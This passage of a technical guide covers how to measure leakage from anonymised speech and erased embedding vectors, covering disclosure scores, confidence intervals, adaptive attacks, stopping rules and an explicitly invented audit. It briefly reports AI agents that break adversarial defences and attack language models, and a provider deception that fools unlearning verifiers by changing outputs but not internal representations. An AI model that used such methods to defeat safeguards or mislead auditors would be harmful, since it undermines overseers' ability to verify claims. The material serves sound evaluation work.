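Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, propose a score based on where the true speaker ranks among N enrolled speakers. If the true speaker lands at rank k in a share p_k of trials, the disclosure at that rank is

log₂(N p_k) bits.

It is zero when every rank is equally common. With 40 speakers, an attacker that always ranks the right one first gets log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. (The paper prints the formula with a sign error, as does *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, but the figures in the latter fit the version above.)

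The latter paper applied the score to the seven systems of the Attacker Challenge. T8-5 and T10-2 had almost the same EER (40.9% and 40.8%), but the true speaker ranked first in 5% of trials for T8-5 and 69% for T10-2. The mean disclosure was 0.03 bits for T8-5 and 3.12 bits for T10-2.

The choice of score may explain little of this difference. The researchers suspect that T10-2's enrollment recordings were effectively unprotected, so the standard attack compared mismatched recordings and failed. For the ranking, they pooled enrollment and trial recordings, which avoids the mismatch but may add easy cases. Stronger attackers showed that T10-2 leaks heavily, using the same score.

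Small disclosures can be sampling error. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 800 trials. With that many trials and 40 ranks, random guessing would produce a mean disclosure of about 0.035 bits, and the most common rank would appear to disclose over 0.5 bits. T8-5's 0.03 bits is therefore indistinguishable from zero. An evaluator can measure this error by shuffling the speakers' identities and recomputing the score.

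The maximum disclosure in these papers is the value at the most revealing rank, pooled over all speakers, so it doesn't measure the risk to the most exposed person. In *Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure*, Šterns, Drossos and colleagues (2026) instead convert the similarity scores for one recording into a probability for each enrolled speaker. They found that some systems with equal error rates of 48% still disclosed as much as 1 bit for a single recording. One bit doubles the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, for example from 2.5% to 5% among 40 speakers.

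### Bits for probes

For a probe, the basic score in bits is the lower bound on leakage, H(z) − L, also called usable information. This score doesn't reflect how many labelled examples the probe needed. Description length also reflects that number, because it adds up the losses during training.

Suppose there are 10,000 balanced labels, which take 10,000 bits to describe without the vectors. The probe's losses add up to 5,500 bits with one eraser and 9,000 with another, but both probes finish with a loss of 0.5 bits per label, so the usable information is 0.5 bits per label in both cases. The excess description length is 500 bits (5,500 − 5,000) for the first eraser and 4,000 for the second, so the second makes the attribute harder to learn. This protects people only from attackers with few labels, so a long description is not evidence of removal if recipients can collect more.

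The best score depends on what a recipient might do:

| What a recipient might do | Score | Value if nothing leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Search many people and act only on confident matches | Success at a low false-match rate | The false-match rate itself |
| Link a recording to one of N known people | Linkability, for each speaker | 1/N |
| Isolate one person without knowing the name | Singling out | About 37%, higher in small groups |
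| Combine the voice with other clues | Disclosure in bits | 0 |
| Predict an attribute from many labelled vectors | Usable information | 0 |
| Predict an attribute from few labelled vectors | Description length | The length without the vectors |

The EER is still useful for comparison with older results.

### Adding facts about the speaker

In one test from their location study, Thiombiano and colleagues used B1, one recording per speaker and groups of 12,800 people. With the voice alone, the semi-informed attacker singled out a speaker 38.0% of the time, barely above the 36.8% expected by chance. For people living alone, an attacker that also knew the household size and the smallest census area succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 37.8% by chance.

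These facts reduced the candidates from 12,800 to 24 on average, which is about 9 bits of information. A voice was often enough to identify one person among 24, even when it was too weak a clue to do so among thousands. Knowing the location of even 10% of the speakers raised the success rate.

Side information added little when the attacker had plenty of speech. With 30 recordings per speaker and groups of 3,200, the attacker reached 95% from the voice alone. Testing the voice alone is therefore most misleading for short recordings, where the protection looks best.

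The made-up locations were unrelated to accent, so a real attacker who could compare someone's accent with their address might do better. But isolating the wrong person counts as a success in this test, so 71.8% is not the share of people the attacker identified correctly.

### Publishing the raw scores

An evaluator can't know which measure later readers will want. Šterns and colleagues therefore separate the attack from its interpretation in their framework for linkage attacks. The attack produces one set of similarity scores for same-speaker pairs and another for different-speaker pairs, and the evaluator then computes privacy measures from these scores. If the evaluator publishes the scores, other researchers can apply new measures to an old system without its audio or the attacker's network.

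Two unlabelled lists are not enough for some measures. A reader needs to know which scores come from the same trial recording to compute linkability, and which come from the same speaker to compute individual risk. The published file should include a coded identifier for each trial, its speaker and the enrolled speaker. It should also keep a separate score for each enrollment recording, because a reader can't recover the highest similarity from an average. For a probe, the equivalent is a table of true labels, predicted probabilities and coded identifiers. Computing new measures from this data can change how a reader interprets an attack, but not how strong the attack was.

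### What counts as chance

If 70% of the people in a dataset are men, a probe that always answers "man" has an accuracy of 70%. A probe that is right about 70% of the men and 70% of the women has the same accuracy, although it has learned a lot. An accuracy of 70% therefore doesn't show whether a probe has learned anything. Averaging the accuracy over the two classes distinguishes the two probes, giving 50% for the first and 70% for the second.

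The wrong baseline can make a weak classifier look good. Rahman and colleagues predicted speakers' age groups from single unprotected recordings with 76% accuracy, compared with 71% for guessing at random in proportion to how common each group is. With three groups, a baseline of 71% implies that the largest contains at least 82% of the recordings, so always guessing that group would be more accurate than the classifier.

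Accuracy reliably below chance is also leakage, because an attacker can reverse the answers. An EER above 50% therefore does not indicate better protection than an EER of 50%. In *AegisVox*, Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured an EER of 63% on anonymized medical conversations, which became 37% when they reversed the direction of the score. In *Beyond EER* (2026), every system exceeded 50% on one type of trial.

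The evaluator should choose the score's direction on development data. Choosing it on the test data guarantees an EER of at most 50%, even for an attacker that guesses, so Singh and colleagues present the lower EER only as a sensitivity analysis. A flawed split can push a probe's accuracy below chance. With 50 women and 50 men, leaving one person out for testing makes the other sex more common in the training data, so a probe that guesses the most common label is always wrong.

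### How many cases and how many people

With n balanced, independent cases, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is √(0.25/n), or 1.6 points for 1,000 cases. A 95% confidence interval extends about 3.1 points either way, so a measured accuracy of 52% is compatible with guessing. To have an 80% chance of telling a true accuracy of 52% from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the evaluator needs

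n ≈ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.4996)² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900 cases.

A true accuracy of 55% takes only about 780 cases, but 51% takes about 19,600.

Pairs of recordings are rarely independent. The 997 same-speaker pairs in the 2024 evaluation come from only 29 enrolled speakers, and if an attacker succeeds on one recording by a speaker, it is more likely to succeed on the next. If each speaker contributes m pairs whose results have a correlation of ρ, then n pairs are worth about

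n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 34 pairs per speaker and a correlation of 0.2, chosen for illustration, 997 pairs are worth about 130, and the standard error is nearly three times as large as the simple formula gives.

The usual remedy is to resample by speaker. The evaluator draws as many speakers as the test contains, at random and with replacement, and keeps all their pairs. A different-speaker pair involves two people, so the number of times it is included should be the product of the number of times each was drawn. The evaluator then recomputes the score. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. With only 29 speakers, this interval is still rough, and adding new speakers improves it more than adding new recordings of the same ones.

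In one test, Tsaprazlis and colleagues used 100,000 pairs built from six synthetic voices and computed confidence intervals by resampling the pairs. Such an interval can be very narrow without indicating what the result would be for a seventh voice. Singh and colleagues resampled whole conversations, which accounts for dependence within a conversation but not for the same person appearing in several.

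By the same rule, an evaluator should resample vectors by person, and a language model's test questions by fact if several questions test the same fact. Resampling does not measure differences between training runs, so the evaluator still needs to train with several seeds.

### Testing for absence

A test may find no significant difference from chance only because it was too small. As Singh and colleagues put it, "An interval crossing zero does not establish equivalence." To support a claim that the attribute is absent, the evaluator has to set the largest acceptable leakage before the test and then check that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

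If the developer can accept a probe accuracy up to two points from chance (50%), the confidence interval must lie entirely between 48% and 52%, because accuracy below 50% also indicates leakage.

| Independent cases | Measured accuracy | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 46.9–53.1% | Too few cases to decide |
| 5,000 | 50.4% | 49.0–51.8% | Within the limit |
| 5,000 | 51.5% | 50.1–52.9% | Some leakage, possibly above the limit |
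| 100,000 | 51.0% | 50.7–51.3% | Some leakage, but within the limit |

With 1,000 cases, no result could pass, not even exactly 50%. A developer who wants to pass therefore has a reason to use more cases, whereas the rule "no significant difference" is easier to pass with fewer.

The limit on acceptable leakage should depend on the harm it would cause, and may have to be very low for a claim about individuals. If an attacker fails on all n independently chosen people, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share it could succeed on is about 3/n. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people are exposed, the evaluator needs about 3,000 people and no successes. With the 29 enrolled speakers in the 2024 evaluation, even zero successes would only show that the share is below about 10%.

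The interval describes how the result might vary if the evaluator repeated the same attack on other people from the same population. It does not account for stronger attacks. On T10-2, the standard attacker of 2024 had an EER of 40.36%, and a later attacker had an EER of 6.68%. Testing more speakers would have narrowed the interval around 40.36% but would not have moved the estimate closer to 6.68%.

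## Deciding when to stop and writing the verdict

The evaluator can stop once one sound attack beats the stated limit, because that refutes the removal claim. If every attack fails, the evaluator has to decide how much effort is enough.

### An attack designed for each defence

In research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a classifier's answer, failed attacks have often proved little about whether a defence works. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

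Many early defences had been tested only against ready-made attacks, so researchers began to demand adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs after seeing the complete defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen recent defences they examined, at least partly, without needing new techniques. The defences' developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

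Retraining an attacker on anonymized speech or erased vectors meets only part of this standard, because an adaptive attack may also need a different objective, input or type of network.

Tramèr and colleagues offer an informal rule that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but isn't robust. In erasure, for example, rotating every vector stops a probe trained on the originals, and LEACE stops linear probes even when a nonlinear pattern still reveals the attribute. A standard set of attacks is therefore a useful first check, but the evaluator should also ask what the method being tested is likely to leave behind. If an eraser compares the two classes with kernels of five widths, for instance, the evaluator should look for patterns finer than the narrowest kernel. In unlearning, Łucki and colleagues likewise tailored their string search to RMU.

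Tramèr and colleagues also argued that nobody could automate this work, but AI agents have since weakened that argument. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that in 2025 a group of agents together broke 87% of defences written as exercises and 37% of those from real research code. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty existing methods. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on, so they may share the blind spots of the people who wrote it, but they are still an inexpensive addition to a human team.

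### When to stop

An evaluator can stop after spending as much money, data and time as a plausible attacker would, but this budget is more useful as a minimum than as a reason to stop. The evaluator may underestimate the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which broke twelve defences of language models fully or substantially, holds that an evaluation should not artificially restrict the attacker's computing power. For a published artifact, the budget also has to cover future years. If the price of computing halves every two years, an attack that costs $80,000 today will cost $5,000 in eight years. Matching an attacker's budget also doesn't account for better attack ideas. The attack that cut the EER of the anonymizer T10-2 to 6.68% relied on better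 input features and training data.

The evaluator can also plot the attack's success against its computing time and training data, and stop when the curve levels off. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests doubling the number of steps and checking that success does not rise.

One of the thirteen defences shows the value and the weakness of this rule. It used a separate detector for each class to reject altered images. Under the developers' own attack, it still handled 30% of images correctly, but that attack needlessly targeted detectors that had no influence on the result. Tramèr and colleagues aimed at one wrong class at a time, which reduced the figure to 11%. Doubling the steps to 200 and trying 10 random starting points lowered it by only one more percentage point. This small gain, along with the simplicity of the defence and of their attack, convinced them that they were close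 to the limit. But if the developers had run the same check on their attack, the curve might have levelled off near 30%, so a flat curve does not rule out a better attack.

A curve can also look flat while it is still rising. If each doubling of the training data adds one point of accuracy, a test with 5,000 cases can easily miss the gain from a single doubling, even though ten doublings would add ten points.

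Another reason to stop is that independent teams no longer improve on each other's attacks. This guards against one team's blind spots, but not against those that all the teams share. The teams in the VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge, for example, all chose from one list of permitted models and datasets, and their best EER on T10-2 was more than three times the later figure.

Teams with equal scores may also have succeeded on different people, so the evaluator should train a new classifier on the combined outputs of their probes and score it on new people. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends counting an input as broken if any attack breaks it. That rule is fair for adversarial examples because the attacker can see whether the classifier's answer changed. An attacker using probes to guess someone's sex can't tell which probe is right, so the rule would give credit for lucky guesses.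 Among ten probes that flip coins, at least one is right for 99.9% of people.

Since each rule fails in a different way, it is safest to stop only when all three are satisfied, and to date the result.

### Different teams for defence and attack

Tomashenko and colleagues call for evaluation in two stages, in which competing teams develop and revise the anonymizers and the attacks. Their main reason is that the fixed attacker used in 2024 made protection look better than it was. Entrants also had the attack scripts, so they could adjust an anonymizer until that attacker failed, whether or not the voice was better hidden. A separate attack team gets credit when it succeeds, so it has a reason to investigate a failed attack instead of accepting it.

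*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* made a team's results official only for attacks on other teams' anonymizers. Attacks on a team's own system also counted if the team had released the code by a deadline, presumably because everyone then had the same knowledge of the system. The 2026 challenge follows this approach only in part. Both of its tracks are for anonymizers, and the organizers again supply the attacker. Miao and colleagues describe this attacker as the strongest threat model considered to date, much as the organizers described the attackers of 2022 and 2024.

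Unlearning has had competitions too. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, report on the first one, held at NeurIPS, where entrants built the unlearning methods and the organizers designed the test. The ranking of the leading methods stayed stable when the organizers varied the test, but all the variations belonged to one framework, so a different kind of attack might still change the order. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) invited unlearning methods for language models and scored them on the organizers' benchmark. Adding a round in which other teams attack the winning models would bring such competitions closer to the two-stage proposal.

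Outside evaluators already do some of this work. For example, Łucki and colleagues attacked other researchers' RMU model, and the UK AI Security Institute contributed an attack to the study by Che and colleagues.

An outside evaluator needs access to a model's internal representations as well as its outputs. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, warns that the honesty of companies offering it is often questionable. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built a deception in which the provider changes the model's responses but not its internal representations. On average, it fooled verifiers that check only outputs at least 97% of the time. Their own verifier, which compares the internal representations before and after unlearning, rejected more than 99% of these deceptions.

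That result is good evidence for giving auditors internal access, but a changed representation does not prove removal. RMU, for example, changes activations but leaves most of the knowledge in the weights. A provider could also devise a new way to deceive this verifier. An auditor should therefore get the weights, the original model and the forget set, and run its own attacks.

### A constructed audit

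The following audit and its numbers are invented. A recruitment company wants to give researchers 768-dimensional vectors of job applications, and says it has removed the applicants' sex with LEACE. Before testing begins, the company and the auditors agree to test the claim that nobody who has the vectors, the eraser's formula and 80,000 erased vectors labelled by sex can predict sex from a single vector with more than 52% accuracy. The claim covers predictions that rely on occupation or any other information the vectors keep.

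The auditors test on 5,000 new applicants, half of them women, with one vector each.

| Probe | Tested on | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on original vectors | Original vectors | 97.0% | 96.5–97.5% |
| Trained on original vectors | Erased vectors | 51.0% | 49.6–52.4% |
| Linear, retrained on erased vectors | Erased vectors | 50.4% | 49.0–51.8% |
| Nonlinear, retrained on erased vectors | Erased vectors | 61.0% | 59.6–62.4% |

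The 97.0% is a positive control. The labels are sound, and the original vectors reveal sex almost completely.

The 51.0% is only weak evidence of removal, because this probe was never trained on erased vectors. The interval also extends above 52%, so the result would not meet the agreed limit even for this weak attacker.

The 50.4% result is better evidence because its whole interval lies between 48% and 52%. It supports a claim about linear probes and single vectors, though the auditors should still check the result within each occupation.

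The probe's 61.0% accuracy refutes the company's claim. The probe was right about 3,050 applicants, 550 more than expected from guessing, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of even 100. The same procedure scores 50.3% with shuffled labels, so the test is not leaking the answers. An accuracy of 61% requires at least 0.035 bits of information about sex per vector, out of a possible 1 bit.

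The auditors could stop here, but the company wants to know how large the leak is. On a separate group of development applicants, the nonlinear probe scores 59.2% with 20,000 labelled vectors, 60.7% with 40,000 and 61.1% with 80,000. A second team, using other types of probe, reaches 60.8%. The auditors stop and report 61% as the best result so far.

### Several vectors from one person

Someone who applies for eleven jobs may appear in the data eleven times. Suppose an attacker knows which vectors belong together, runs the 61% probe on each, and accepts the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the vote is right with probability

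Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.61^k × 0.39^(11−k) ≈ 0.775,

or about 77%. With 51 vectors it would be right about 95% of the time. Even a probe at the agreed limit of 52% would reach about 55% with eleven vectors, so a claim meant to protect people should set its limit per person instead of per vector.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because one person's applications repeat much of the same text. If all eleven predictions are always identical, the vote is right 61% of the time, the same as a single prediction. If they are identical for a random half of the applicants and independent for the others, the vote is right about 69% of the time.

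Data can still be unsafe when the probe's errors are correlated. Suppose the probe is always right for 22% of applicants and guesses at random for the rest. Its accuracy is 61%, and a majority vote over its eleven answers for each applicant is no better. But the attacker can tell which answers to trust, because eleven random guesses all agree only about once in 1,000 times. When all eleven answers agree, they are almost certainly right. More than a fifth of the applicants therefore have no protection, even though the average accuracy is still 61%.

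Auditors should therefore measure accumulation on real groups of vectors and report how often the attacker is right when it is most confident. A majority vote is also a weak way to combine predictions because it ignores how confident each one is. A classifier trained on whole groups of vectors may do better.

The standard speech attacker averages about 15 enrollment recordings per speaker, but the rules of the Attacker Challenge required it to score each anonymized trial recording separately. A real attacker who knows that several anonymized recordings come from the same customer account could combine those too.

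### Three verdicts

The company might publish any of these statements about the constructed audit:

- Too strong: "We have removed sex from the vectors, and independent tests confirm it." The nonlinear probe contradicts this. Even if every probe had failed, the tests would have covered only the attackers that the auditors tried.
- Too weak: "Some information about sex may remain." This would be true after almost any test, and it conceals a leak that the auditors have measured.
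- Justified: "On 1 December 2026, a nonlinear probe trained on 80,000 labelled erased vectors predicted the sex of new applicants with 61% accuracy (95% interval 59.6–62.4%), where guessing gives 50%. This refutes the claim that such an attacker cannot exceed 52%. Retrained linear probes stayed within the limit. We did not test attackers who combine several applications by one person, and they may do better."

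If the nonlinear probe had also stayed within the limit, the justified verdict would be that none of the listed attackers exceeded 52% by that date.

The company will probably respond by switching to a nonlinear eraser and rerunning the same probe. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on its test data. If the company keeps adjusting the eraser until a known attack fails, that attack has become part of the design process. The auditors need to develop a new attack on the finished version and score it on applicants they have not used before.

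### A short reporting form

The form below is a proposal, completed for the constructed audit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact | Erased application vectors, version 1.0, 768 dimensions |
| Attribute and claim | Recorded sex; at most 52% accuracy from one vector |
| Attacker | Has the vectors, the exact formula and 80,000 labelled erased vectors; no other facts about applicants |
| Who attacked | Two outside teams, neither of which built the eraser |
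| Controls | Original vectors: 97.0%; shuffled labels: 50.3%; both retrained probes found planted signals of 0.01 bits |
| Best result | 61.0% (59.6–62.4%), nonlinear probe |
| Other attacks | Retrained linear probe: 50.4%; probe trained on originals: 51.0% |
| Not tested | Several vectors per person; attackers who know the applicant's occupation |
| Utility | Accuracy for job category: 84% before erasure, 82% after |
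| Date | 1 December 2026; retest due by 1 December 2027 |

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises listing a few different, carefully tuned attacks, with all their settings, rather than many similar ones. The evaluator should also publish the code and the exact artifact tested. When researchers re-examined a group of defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

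A new test is due when any of the following happens:

- The developer changes the eraser, the network that produces the vectors, or the population they describe. An attack designed for the old version may fail on the new one for reasons unrelated to removal.
- Recipients gain something that the tested attacker lacked, such as a leaked random seed, a list of applicants' occupations, or more vectors per person.
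- Someone publishes a stronger attack on a similar system, or the field replaces its standard attacker, as the VoicePrivacy organizers did in 2026.
- The retest date arrives. Nobody may have noticed the other triggers, and AI agents are making new attacks cheaper to develop.

Retesting vectors that the company has already published can still help it decide whether to warn the people those vectors describe and whether to release more.
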